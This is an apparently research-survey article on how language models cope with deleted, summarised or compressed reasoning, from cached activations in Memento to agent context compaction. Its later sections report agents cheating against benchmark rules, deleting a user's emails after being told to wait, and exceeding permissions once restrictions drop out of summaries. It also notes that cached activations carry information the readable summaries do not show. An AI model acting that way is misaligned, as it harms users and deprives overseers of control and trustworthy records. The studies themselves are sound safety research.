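
The model can still derive the total again from the question, which takes about as many tokens as the first attempt. If it now gets 1,326, the mismatch shows that one of the two totals is wrong but not which one, so the model may need a third attempt. It may also make the same mistake twice, and then the wrong totals will agree.

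The model can also test a consequence of the result. The numbers 48, 12 and 90 are all multiples of 3, so the total must be one too, and 1,316 is not. This check takes one line, but it doesn't show where the error is, and it would have missed an error of 30, which is also a multiple of 3. Some problems allow a complete test, such as putting a solution back into its equation, but for many others no test is much shorter than solving the problem again.

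A right answer can also hide a wrong step. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) looks at 24 pieces of reasoning that contained an error but ended in the right answer. In seven, the error was numerical or algebraic and didn't change the answer. If a summary includes the wrong number and a later step uses it, testing the first answer will not have caught the error.

Models often miss mistakes even when they can see their earlier steps, so hiding those steps can remove only a limited amount of checking. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue with everything in view. The models corrected the error in 27% of the continuations, and some of the other continuations reached the right answer without using the wrong step. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reported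 a similar test, in which every model except DeepSeek's R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy when errors were planted in its reasoning.

### Reopening a hidden step

One way to avoid the problem is to hide old reasoning without deleting it. *LightThinker++* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopted this design after an earlier version, LightThinker, lost numbers that the model still needed.

LightThinker trains a model to compress each paragraph of its reasoning into seven or nine special tokens, which carry information only through their cached activations. In one problem from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the model found the right answer while reasoning but then wrote a wrong final solution. It needed the numbers 8,000, 4,000 and 24,000, but the second compression seems to have kept only the last two, and the model wrote 4,000 in the wrong place. The model could still see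 the question, so it could have recalculated the missing number, but it probably had no sign that anything was missing.

Zhu and colleagues call such failures common on GSM8K, though the failures have a modest net effect on scores there. LightThinker scored 0.8 points below full context with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 3.2 points below with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

LightThinker++ stores every step as both full text and a written summary, and the model chooses which version it sees. The model finishes a step with a commit action, after which the system stores the full text and shows only the summary. The expand action brings back the full text of a chosen step, and fold hides it again. In the shop example, the model could commit the four lines, expand them if it doubted the total, correct line 2 and fold them again. The model can therefore reread its earlier steps, but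 the system has to keep their full text outside the context.

A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the training examples with its earlier steps hidden in the same way. Zhu and colleagues kept only examples that reached the right answer and used all three actions.

The trained Qwen model reopened steps more often on harder questions. Expand and fold made up 5.8% of its memory actions on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 21.5% on GPQA, a harder science test. These are shares of actions, so they overstate the share of steps the model reopened. If every expand has a matching fold, the model reopened a step about once for every seven commits on GPQA, or about once per question, since it commits seven or eight times per question. Some of these reopenings may be habit, because every training example contained at least one.

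Zhu and colleagues tested a version that could only commit, to measure how much reopening helps. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over four tests. The brackets show the points lost compared with full context, and a minus sign marks a gain. The tight limit allows the model only a small, fixed number of tokens per round, while the loose limit lets it use whatever remains of its context budget.

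| Model and limit | Full context | Commit only | Commit, expand and fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, tight | 59.6 | 53.6 (+6.0) | 60.0 (−0.4) |
| Qwen 7B, loose | 60.1 | 57.0 (+3.1) | 62.5 (−2.4) |
| Llama 8B, tight | 60.5 | 53.0 (+7.4) | 61.6 (−1.1) |
| Llama 8B, loose | 59.7 | 56.9 (+2.8) | 61.1 (−1.3) |

Both models lose accuracy when they cannot reopen earlier work, but do at least as well as with full context when they can. The loss is about half as large or less under the loose limit, as one would expect if the models use the extra room to rederive lost results. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the commit-only models write redundant, circular explanations to fill gaps in their memory.

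The loss also varies by benchmark. Under the tight limit, the commit-only Qwen model scored 2.4 points below full context on GSM8K and MMLU, but 9.6 points below it on GPQA. Its GPQA score was 24.8%, no better than guessing.

These figures don't isolate re-checking. Zhu and colleagues saw the model reopen steps both to verify earlier reasoning and to recover facts missing from the summary, but they didn't count the two uses separately. In their printed example, the model had worked out that John had two Lego sets, but the summary left out the number, so the model expanded the step to recover it. In a version for web research, expand and fold added only 2.3 points on one test and 2.1 on another.

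### A stale summary next to the full log

Even a model that has the evidence in its input may rely on a summary instead. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Jev, a commercial model that picks one of several given options in a single pass, without writing any reasoning. Each test included a log of a user joining and leaving projects, mixed with entries about other users, and a one-line summary of the user's current projects. The stale version of the summary omitted the user's last change.

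When asked whether the summary was right, Jev accepted 91% of the correct summaries but rejected only 62% of the stale ones. The comparison with a reasoning model covers only logs of up to 8,000 tokens, on which Jev did somewhat better:

| Model | Stale summaries rejected |
|---|---|
| Jev | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, single pass | 74% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with written reasoning | 95% |

The two Qwen rows are the most informative because they come from the same model. Checking this summary means following up to 16 changes in order, and Qwen was much more reliable at this when it could write the steps down. Jev rejected almost none of the stale summaries when the log was long and the summary left out one of only two changes.

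Written reasoning helps less when the model isn't asked to check. When Yang and colleagues asked only which projects the user belonged to, the reasoning Qwen model answered at least 96% of the questions correctly without a summary. With a stale summary attached to the log, it answered 83% correctly and Jev answered 58%. Jev's confidence was almost no help in identifying mistakes that came from the summary.

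The model could see the log throughout, so the test measures whether a model will use a source it has, not how well it checks a summary once the source is gone.

Access to a source may also be of little use if the source is hard to search. In a memory test in *Thinking Outside the Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small open model could search an archive before answering. It got 95.6% of the answers right with a reliable memory note, 21.1% with no note and 10.0% with a corrupted note. With a corrupted note, it searched the archive in about two thirds of the runs. More searching could not have helped much, because the model searched every time without a note and still got only 21.1% right.

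### When only the wrong answer survives

The most direct test of rechecking work after it has been deleted is Kwon's (2026) *Reclaim Evaluation*. In a typical problem, the model has to find the price of 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which is $46. Kwon planted a false subtotal, "the pens come to $27", so that the model committed to a total of $55. Kwon then started a new session from a short note about the first, told the model that the pens subtotal was wrong, and asked it to recheck.

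Neither Llama-3.1-8B nor the much stronger grok-4.3 ever recovered the right answer when the note contained only the wrong total. The original question was gone too, so the models had nothing to calculate from. When the note contained the items and prices instead, Llama recovered the answer 99% of the time and grok every time.

With an empty note, Llama and grok always declined to answer. With the wrong total in the note, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of cases and grok in 57%. Four other models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined with either note. But when Kwon required a number and did not let the models decline, the six models in that test returned the old wrong total in 49% to 100% of cases.

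Most reasoning systems keep the question, so other parts of the experiment come closer to their situation. These are Llama's results on the arithmetic problems when Kwon pointed out the wrong subtotal:

| What Llama could see | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 50–79% |
| Note with the items, prices and wrong results | 61–70% |
| Note with the items and prices only | 99% |

The range in the first row reflects how many turns the model had spent reusing the wrong figure, with only 24 attempts per setting. Still, Llama did about as well from a note as from the whole conversation when both included the wrong results, and far better when the note left them out. Grok got every answer right from either kind of note.

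This is encouraging for deletion, but it doesn't test the hardest part of checking, which is finding the mistake. Kwon told the model where the mistake was, and the false subtotal came without a calculation, so there was no faulty line to reread. No published experiment seems to plant a mistake in a model's own derivation, delete the derivation but keep the question, and count how often the model finds the mistake unprompted. There is less direct evidence on re-checking than on the other three abilities that draw on earlier text.

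### Does a fresh view help?

Kwon's last row fits the common argument for deletion that a model isn't biased toward an earlier attempt it can't see. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this argument on 11 reasoning models. Each model attempted problems from the question alone, and again with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt and an instruction to verify them first.

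On contest mathematics, the wrong solutions lowered the scores of most of the open models by 10 to 20 points. GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on ten problems from the 2024 AIME. The strongest models lost much less. GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points on any of four contests, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most about 4. Telling the open models that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the new attempts still resembled the wrong one in structure.

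However, earlier work is often right, and Cheng and colleagues found that correct solutions in the prompt generally raised accuracy. Suppose a wrong solution lowers accuracy by 15 points and a right one raises it by 30. Deleting earlier solutions then raises average accuracy only if more than two thirds of them are wrong.

Commitment also seems weaker for natural mistakes than for planted ones. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) showed 14 models the same planted error either as the user's statement or as their own. They corrected it 64.5% less often when it appeared as their own. When models were shown errors they had really made and missed, but presented as the user's, they caught only 4% to 11% of them. These models did not reason at length before answering, and adding the word "Wait" after the planted error removed most of the difference without deleting anything. Reasoning models often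 write "Wait" by themselves.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in 30 texts, including code and documents, with and without the conversation that had produced each text. The scores combine the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and a single review in the original session 27.1%, a difference well within chance. A second review in the original session did clearly worse, at 21.7%. Song first reported that the fresh session also clearly outperformed a single review, but withdrew that claim after excluding one run with unreliable records. The fresh reviewer could inspect the complete text, unlike a model continuing from a short summary.

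A summary lets the model re-check a doubtful result without being influenced by it only if the summary omits that result. "The bill comes to £1,316" keeps the model committed to the total and removes the line that would reveal the mistake. Adding "total not yet checked" might help, but the results with labelled solutions suggest that a weaker model would still favour £1,316. Starting again from the question avoids this but means repeating all the work.

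### Checking before the deletion

A system can also check the summary while the source is still available. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, traced 35 failed runs of an agent that used office, shopping and similar apps. In 29 of them, the action that made the run fail followed a specific entry in a summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in the apps' output and 3 contradicted it.

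Min and Chen therefore had Jev compare each new entry with the apps' outputs and the previous summary, and deleted entries that had no source in either. This raised the share of tasks that the agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. Jev's weakness with stale summaries matters less here, because finding one supporting record is the kind of task it does well. But an outdated entry can still pass the check if it appears in the previous summary, which counts as a source.

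The method would not suit a calculation, because nearly every useful result in one comes from the model's own reasoning rather than an outside source. The system would have to check the steps themselves. For the shop's bill, it would multiply 35 by 12 again before the earlier steps are cut, while the model can still see which line to correct.

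## Information kept in cached activations but not in the text

Under block masking, a summary's cached entries may hold traces of the deleted reasoning. A restart would remove these traces. Kontonis and colleagues measured how much they matter in Memento, a method they released in April 2026 for training models to summarise their reasoning in blocks.

### How Memento works

A Memento model writes a block of reasoning and then a short summary of it, with special markers around each. When the summary ends, the system removes the block from the KV cache. The model can then attend only to the question, the summaries so far and the block it is writing.

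One 2026 AIME problem asks for the sum of the 10th terms of all sequences of whole numbers that start at 4, rise in equal steps and include both 24 and 34. After its first block, the Memento version of Qwen3-32B recorded the general formula, 4 + (n − 1)d, and noted that the step d must be 1, 2, 5 or 10. Nothing else from the block is needed, since the formula and these steps give 10th terms of 13, 22, 49 and 94, which add up to 178.

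The training data contain 228,000 solutions to mathematics, science and programming problems, written by the open model QwQ-32B. Kontonis and colleagues first asked a strong model to divide whole solutions into blocks, but it did this badly. They then split the job into smaller steps:

1. A program divides the solution into sentences and keeps code and multi-line equations whole.
2. A version of GPT-5 scores each boundary between sentences from 0 (the middle of a thought) to 3 (a major change of direction).
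3. A program chooses the boundaries, with at least 200 tokens in each block.
4. GPT-5 writes a summary of each block, and a separate GPT-5 call marks it out of 10. A summary that scores below 8 goes back for rewriting, with comments.

In step 3, the program maximises

(1/K) Σ s_b − 0.5 · σ/μ

where K is the number of blocks, s_b are the scores of the chosen boundaries, and σ and μ are the standard deviation and mean of the block lengths. The second term prevents very uneven blocks. The average block has about 1,150 tokens and its summary about 194, so a solution shrinks from roughly 10,900 tokens to 1,850.

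Rewriting the summaries mostly restores formulas and numbers. In a problem about basketball play-offs, the first summary named the method but left out the equation that links each game to the one before, and it scored 5. The judge listed what was missing, and the second version scored 8. Of the first versions, 28% reached 8, compared with 92% after rewriting.

The same judge wrote the comments and gave the marks, so these figures probably overstate how much the rewriting helped. In the conference version, Kontonis and colleagues also had GPT-5.5, which played no part in making the data, mark the summaries. Its average mark for how well a summary could replace its block rose from 5.04 to 7.47. The rewriting did improve the summaries, but their average is still below 8 on this stricter measure.

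Training has two stages, each with five passes over 31,000 of the solutions. In the first, the model can attend to all the earlier text and learns the format. In the second, it can't attend to a block after that block's summary ends. It can still attend to the block while processing the summary, so training can teach it to store useful information from the block in the summary's activations as well as its words.

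### The same summary with a different cache

Activations can carry such information because of how a transformer builds them. In simplified form, each layer updates the activation x of token i like this:

x̃_i = x_i + Attention(x_1, …, x_i)

new x_i = x̃_i + MLP(x̃_i)

The MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, so attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. After one layer, a summary token's activation can include information from the block, and the next layer computes the token's key and value from that activation. If a summary contains the product 1,081, its cached keys and values could also hold traces of the 920 and 161 that the model added to get it.

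The cache clearly has room for such traces in addition to the words, although most of its space cannot hold anything the model could use separately. Qwen3-8B's cache takes 144 kilobytes per token, or about 28 megabytes for a summary of average length, while the words themselves would fit in about 400 bytes.

Kontonis and colleagues explain in a blog post that they had considered using restarts, which would have been much easier to build. To see what a restart would cost, they ran the same trained Qwen3-8B in two ways:

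1. In both, the model writes a block and its summary with the block in view.
2. In the normal arrangement, the system removes the block and keeps the summary's cached entries. In the restart arrangement, it discards those entries too, and the network rereads the question and all the summaries without any blocks.
3. The model writes the next block.

On AIME 2024, accuracy was 66.1% with the kept entries and 50.8% with the rebuilt ones, a difference of 15.3 points.

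Each restart changes only the cached numbers, not the network's weights or the words in view, so the loss must come from the change in the cache. After the first restart, the model writes a different second block, so the second summary also differs between the two runs. Some of the 15 points may therefore come from worse later text that the cache change caused.

The normal score averages 64 runs per problem and the restart score only 8, which makes the restart score noisier but doesn't bias it. With 30 problems, the standard errors from random sampling are at most about 1.1 and 3.2 points, which puts the true difference on these problems between 9 and 22 points. Kontonis and colleagues report this test for one checkpoint and one contest, so the difference could be quite different with another model or contest.

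### A passcode in a hidden block

Kontonis and colleagues tested whether details of a block survive in the cache by inserting a random five-digit passcode into the second block of real AIME 2025 solutions. The passcode did not appear in the summaries. The researchers ran the network over 15,000 such texts with block masking, then trained a separate small network, called a probe, to predict each digit from the cached entries of the summaries. No passcode appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them. Guessing gets 10% of the digits right.

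| Cached entries | 4th layer | Last layer | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, summary of block 2 | 51.6% | 64.9% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, summary of block 3 | 10.8% | 26.5% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, summary of block 2 | 53.8% | 68.7% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, summary of block 3 | 12.8% | 22.4% | 23.0% |

The model wrote the second summary with the passcode in view, and the probe recovered about two thirds of the digits. The result for the third summary is more surprising, because the system had already removed the second block when the model began the third, so any trace of the passcode had to pass through the second summary's cached entries. As a check, the researchers probed the first summary, which comes before the passcode, and recovered 10.8% and 10.7% of the digits, about what guessing would give.

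The signal is stronger in the last layer than in the fourth layer, where it is almost absent in the third summary. This makes sense, since information needs at least one layer for each step from block to summary to later text. The researchers probed only these two layers of the Qwen models, so the results don't show where between them the signal builds up.

These percentages are for single digits. If the probe's errors were independent, it would recover the whole passcode about 12% of the time from Qwen3-8B's second summary and about 0.1% of the time from the third. One block later, the cache still holds some information about the passcode, but far too little to reconstruct it.

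Kontonis and colleagues conclude that the channel comes from the architecture and does not have to be learned. The equations above support this, since any transformer can pass information this way, but the experimental evidence is weaker. They trained a four-layer toy network on blocks of five random digits, each followed by a running total. A probe recovered about 25% of the digits from the next block's summary and about 13% from seven blocks later. As the network's accuracy on its task rose from 77% to 95% during training, the share recovered stayed at 17–19%.

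But the running totals reveal something about the digits. If the totals stay visible, subtracting one from the next gives the sum of five hidden digits, and the best guess from that sum is right for 16% of the digits. The visible totals could therefore account for the 13% and for most of the 17–19%, but explaining the 25% requires hidden traces. The passcode test doesn't have this problem because the passcode was unrelated to the visible text.

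### Can the model read the traces?

A probe can find information that the model never uses. The passcode was irrelevant to the problem, so the model did not need it.

A test in *AbridgeKV* (2026) comes closer to actual use. Its model compresses each block into the cached entries of special pause tokens, which have no readable content, and has been trained to use those entries. The researchers inserted a sentence such as "Denote this intermediate result as Q_7 = 7391" into AIME solutions and then, one to eight compressions later, prompted the model for the number. The model's most likely next tokens were the correct four digits in 73% of cases, compared with 98% with the full cache.

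Without training, the ability varies greatly. *Thinking Outside the Box*, a 2026 paper by DeLise and Cromelin on sliding-window caches, tested five open models. (The memory test with a corrupted note comes from another paper of the same name.) DeLise and Cromelin put a secret code before some filler and limited the cache to the latest 512 tokens. They asked for the code just after its own cache entry had become inaccessible. There were four possible answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

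| Model | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% |

The two best models are designed with sliding-window attention, so they may have learned to pass information along before it leaves the window. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since Mistral 7B beat the slightly larger Llama, but five models are too few to separate the effect of design from other differences. When the researchers introduced the code with a longer phrase and asked for it a little later, Mistral and Glimmer still got 89% and 96% right, while both Qwen models scored close to chance.

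Training can also create the ability to recover deleted information from cached activations. In *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues (2026) told a model the name of a fruit and had it write a series of numbers. The system then deleted the message naming the fruit, kept the cached entries for the numbers, and asked the model to pick the fruit from a list of five. After reinforcement learning, the model was always right if it had written enough numbers, but unreliable if it had written only 16 or 32 tokens. Given enough tokens, a model trained on fruits could also recall the name of an actor.

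Every transformer can pass information forward through cached activations, but some models do this much better than others. Memento's second training stage gave Qwen3-8B many opportunities to learn to do it.

Kontonis and colleagues point out that people can read Memento's summaries, unlike compressed tokens with no readable content. This advantage is limited because the summaries don't show everything the model can draw on. In *KV-Repurpose* (2026), models occasionally reproduced a user's name from the cache of a passage that did not contain the name, because it had come before the passage when the system built the cache.

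### How much of the loss is lack of practice?

Qwen3-8B was never trained with restarts. Throughout the second stage, it read summaries whose cached entries were computed with the blocks visible. The restart test removed those entries, which could lower the score in two ways that have little to do with what information text can carry.

Ten passes of specialised training may have made the model worse at reading summaries whose cache entries come from the text alone, although a restart isn't completely unfamiliar, since every model processes ordinary prompts this way. Rebuilding a cache can also renumber the kept tokens, as Penaloza and colleagues describe. If Memento's restarts did this, they would have removed the gaps in numbering left by the deleted blocks.

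The model's summaries may also have left out information it needed. If the cache supplied a formula missing from the summary during training, the model would have had no incentive to write the formula down.

Other methods show that text alone can carry more information than one would infer from the 50.8%. Aghajohari and colleagues trained their model with restarts, and it matched its full-context counterpart. Cao and Xie's solver was not trained with restarts, but with the help of a trained summariser it did better on long lists of multiplications than it did with full context. These scores cannot be compared directly with Memento's. Kontonis and colleagues do not compare Memento with restart methods either, because the data, the way of dividing the text, the training and the software all differ.

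Memento also cuts text unusually often, about every 1,150 tokens, so a typical solution in the training data would have eight or nine restarts. Aghajohari and colleagues' models also did very badly when the system cut their text about every thousand tokens without first training them for it. Training recovered part of the loss.

To separate lack of practice from a real limit of the text, researchers could train a second copy of Qwen3-8B on the same solutions for the same number of steps, but with rebuilt entries in the second stage. They could do this by placing a second copy of each summary after the first, and hiding the block and the first copy from everything that follows. The model would then learn to continue from entries that come from the text alone. Testing both models in both arrangements would give four scores, of which only two exist:

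| Second training stage | Tested with kept entries | Tested with rebuilt entries |
|---|---|---|
| Kept entries | 66.1% | 50.8% |
| Rebuilt entries | Unknown | Unknown |

If the score in the bottom right corner were near 66%, practice would explain almost the whole loss. If it stayed near 51%, the cached entries would hold information that the model could not get from summaries of this kind. Better summaries might still supply that information, because GPT-5 wrote the summaries in the training data without knowing which kind of cache the reader would have. A further round of reinforcement learning with restarts would let the model learn to write what it needs.

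Penaloza and colleagues have made the closest comparison so far. They trained agents to play text games or fix software, using four methods of shortening the history: writing a summary, keeping the latest half, letting the model choose which turns to keep, and keeping a sliding window. For each method, they trained some agents with rebuilt caches and others with kept caches. On both sets of games, the two kinds of agent ended up performing about equally well with most of the methods.

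On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs, an agent with rebuilt cache entries and the latest half of its history fixed 53.4%. An agent with kept cache entries and a sliding window fixed 52.7%, and one with full context fixed 51.5%. The first two agents used different methods to shorten their histories, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the cache, but neither shows any sign of a 15-point loss from restarts.

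This makes lack of practice a likely explanation for much of Memento's loss. It doesn't establish how much, because the agents were small (four billion parameters), most comparisons rest on a single training run, and three of the four methods keep exact copies of recent or chosen turns. A copied turn depends less on the cache than a summary a sixth as long as its source. Keeping the caches did clearly reduce computing time, by a factor of 3.7 to 11.3 on one set of games, because the system did not have to process the kept text again after every cut.

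Until someone trains a Memento model with restarts, Memento's scores apply only to systems that keep the cached entries. Running the same checkpoint through an ordinary text interface, with only the summaries passed on, would probably give results closer to the 50.8%.

### When the traces are out of date

Keeping the old entries helps only if the deleted text should still influence the model. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, studied a case where it should not. They put two values for the same item in a long document, then deleted one, leaving the other as the only correct value. The cached entries for the text after the deleted value had been computed while both values were present, and this led models to wrong answers. When the system recomputed the entries for just the 2% of that text most relevant to the question, five models gave exactly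 the right answer in 89.6% to 100% of cases. The largest, with 235 billion parameters, improved substantially.

*Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) reports a similar effect with a Llama model and a record that a later one had replaced. Hiding the old record did not clearly change the model's accuracy on questions about the current situation. Hiding it and also recomputing the activations for the text after it raised accuracy by 18 points over hiding alone, with a wide margin of error (6 to 32 points). The text still included a note with the old conclusion, and hiding that note helped too.

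When a model needs to re-check its work, leaving a doubtful total out of the summary may not be enough, because the summary's cached entries may still carry traces of the total and of the faulty line that produced it. A restart removes those traces. It could therefore be the better choice when the model has reason to distrust a result, even if the same model does worse after restarts on average.

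## Long agent tasks continued from summaries

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, editing files or opening web pages. On a long task, its history can outgrow the context window. Most agents then replace the history with a shorter version, usually a summary, which developers call compaction. After restarting from a summary, a coding agent still has the files it wrote as another record of its work.

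### How compaction works

Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) explains how a conversation fills up in Pi, a coding agent. With the usual form of compaction added, the process goes like this:

1. The scaffold, the program that runs the agent, sends the model its instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request.
2. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to run some tests.
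3. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the conversation nearly fills the context window.
5. The scaffold asks a model to summarise the work so far, deletes the history and starts a new conversation from the summary.

Compaction typically removes 90–99% of the tokens, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). Much of the deleted text is tool output, which the model cannot derive again from the question. Files are not deleted, so an agent whose summary omits how far it got with a program can open the program and check.

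The agent may lose the user's original request. In the mathematics experiments, the model could always see the question, but in some scaffolds the summary replaces everything, including the user's first message.

### Early and late compaction

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested compaction on tasks that take hours, using one open-source scaffold, OpenCode, and three benchmarks. In PaperBench, the agent writes code to replicate a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it rebuilds a program that it can run, without seeing the source code. In PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve a small language model by further training.

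Such runs are expensive, so the samples are small: three papers, two programs and six training tasks, with two runs per task in each setting. A PaperBench score for one model in one setting is therefore based on about six runs.

Scaffolds usually compact the context when the window is 90–95% full. Salle and colleagues instead set fixed thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The compaction counts in this table are averages over all three benchmarks.

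| Model | Context window | Compactions per run at 160K | Compactions per run at 380K | PaperBench score with later compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 4.9 | 0.7 | No measurable change |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.05 million | 15.1 | 2.0 | No measurable change |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 400,000 | 27.7 | 0.8 | Rises from 0.38 to about 0.60 |

Every setting in the experiment allowed compaction, but at the highest threshold Opus 4.6 averaged only 0.7 compactions per run, so at least 29% of its runs had none. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well with many compactions as with few, though there were so few runs that a loss of several points could easily go unnoticed. PostTrainBench scores varied too much to show an effect for any model.

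GPT-5.3-Codex had already reached about 0.60 on PaperBench at a compaction threshold of 260,000 tokens, where it compacted its context about twice per run. On ProgramBench, its score hardly depended on the threshold. Its runs with the most compactions were long, and in them it kept repeating the same tests and rereading the same files. Compaction may have caused the repetition by deleting the record of earlier tests, but repetition also fills the context and triggers more compaction.

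Salle and colleagues also compared five methods of compaction at the lowest threshold. These are the PaperBench scores, where "similar" means no clear difference from the default:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: the agent writes a summary | – | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Remove older reasoning, then summarise | Similar | 0.43 | Similar |
| Summary by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Similar | 0.43 | 0.18 |
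| Default, with the full history saved to a file | Similar | Similar | 0.24 |
| Default, with old tool results deleted along the way | Similar | Similar | Similar |

The second method comes closest to testing the loss of chain of thought. It deletes the reasoning from all but the latest ten turns before the agent writes its summary, but keeps the agent's messages and tool calls. GPT-5.4's loss of 16 points suggests that its reasoning contained information missing from its messages and tool calls, such as why it had chosen one approach over another. The other two models may put more of this information in their messages, or may not need it.

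Saving the full history to a file did not help any of the models, even though nothing was permanently deleted. In an earlier experiment, models that could reopen individual hidden steps recovered their lost performance, but these agents had to search one file containing the entire history. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 may also have had little lost performance to recover.

### Rules that exist only in the conversation

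ProgramBench gives the agent three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. These rules appear only in the first message, which OpenCode deletes at the first compaction. After that, the agent knows a rule only if the latest summary includes it.

Of the three rules, the first summary left out 0.92 on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary instructions include an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged which rules were missing. When it disagreed with a human reader, it had usually counted as kept a rule that the human counted as missing, so the true losses are probably slightly higher.

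Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulating losses, since each summary builds on the previous one and nothing restores a missing rule. Part of the rise may also come from which models wrote the later summaries. Opus 4.6 compacts least often, so the GPT models probably wrote most of them. Summaries by GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 rules on average and those by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73, compared with 0.51 for Opus 4.6.

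Real coding sessions show a similar pattern. Salle and colleagues took 44 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between users and coding agents, and extracted 269 instructions that still applied when the scaffold compacted the history into a summary. These summaries kept 81% of the instructions. They left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone.

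They argue that current benchmarks hide this loss. A benchmark usually sets one fixed goal and lets the agent save its progress on disk, so the agent can recover most of what compaction deletes by rereading its own files. The agent can infer what the user wants from a half-built program, but not that the user forbade internet access or asked to approve each step. Benchmark scores usually don't depend on whether the agent follows such instructions.

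It is less clear whether agents are more likely to break a rule when the summary omits it. Excluding runs that had cheated before the first compaction, agents broke a rule in 0.6% of the intervals after a summary that omitted it and in 0.3% of those after a summary that included it. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents broke 29% of the instructions that became relevant again when the summary had omitted them and 19% when it had included them. Both differences could be due to chance. Compaction cannot be the main cause of Opus 4.6's cheating, because 10 of its 12 cheating runs had broken a rule before any compaction.

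*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of harm. The researchers asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until they said so. Before compaction, the agent deleted no emails in any of the 100 sessions. The researchers then compacted the history into a summary and sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

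The agent never received the same message with its full history for comparison, so the message itself may have prompted some deletions. But summaries kept the instruction in 25 sessions, which implies that the agent deleted emails in about 37% of sessions where the summary dropped the instruction and 8% where the summary kept it. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested agents with deliberately constructed contexts. They never overstepped their permissions with the full context or with a shortened one that kept the restrictions, but did so in 87% of cases when the shortened context omitted the restrictions.

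The loss of users' constraints looks easier to prevent than most losses. In a wider test, summaries kept only 17% of these constraints on average, but over 90% were kept when Wang and colleagues extracted them separately and attached them to the summary. The summarisers were mostly small open models, so the 17% may not apply to the strongest agents.

### Compaction inserted into successful runs

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, report much larger losses. They tested twelve recent models as summarisers on 200 tasks: 79 web searches from BrowseComp, 96 software bugs from SWE-bench and 25 office-style tasks from a private collection. For each task, they proceeded like this:

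1. An agent attempts the task three times. The task stays in the benchmark only if all three attempts succeed.
2. The researchers choose one successful run and cut it after 25%, 50% or 75% of its actions.
3. The model under test shortens the history up to the cut to about 10% of its length in characters.
4. The agent continues from the original instructions, the summary and the files as they were at the cut. It may take only as many further actions as the original run took.

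Within each type of task, the agent stays the same (Claude Opus 4.8 for searches and bugs, GPT-5.5 Codex for office tasks), so differences between the scores come from the summaries. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved after compaction.

| Summariser | Search | Coding | Office tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.0 | 81.2 | 40.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 57.0 | 75.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
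| Kimi K3 | 50.6 | 79.2 | 32.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 51.9 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 59.5 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (lowest) | 31.6 | 67.7 | 8.0 | 46.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 43.2 | 74.2 | 32.0 | 56.7 |

Subtracting these scores from 100 would probably overstate the gap, because the agent's three earlier successes on every task did not have the same limit on actions. If the original run was of typical length, about half of equally good runs would need more actions than it did, even with their full history in view. More than 90% of the failures in each category came from running out of actions.

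Another test by Chen and colleagues shows how strict the action limit is. They had the agent start some coding tasks from scratch with the original files, but allowed it only about three quarters as many actions as the original run had used. Although nothing had been compacted, the agent solved only 48.5% of tasks that it had previously solved in all three attempts. They did not test the agent continuing with its full history under the same limit, which would be needed to measure how much compaction itself reduces performance.

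### Files as a second memory

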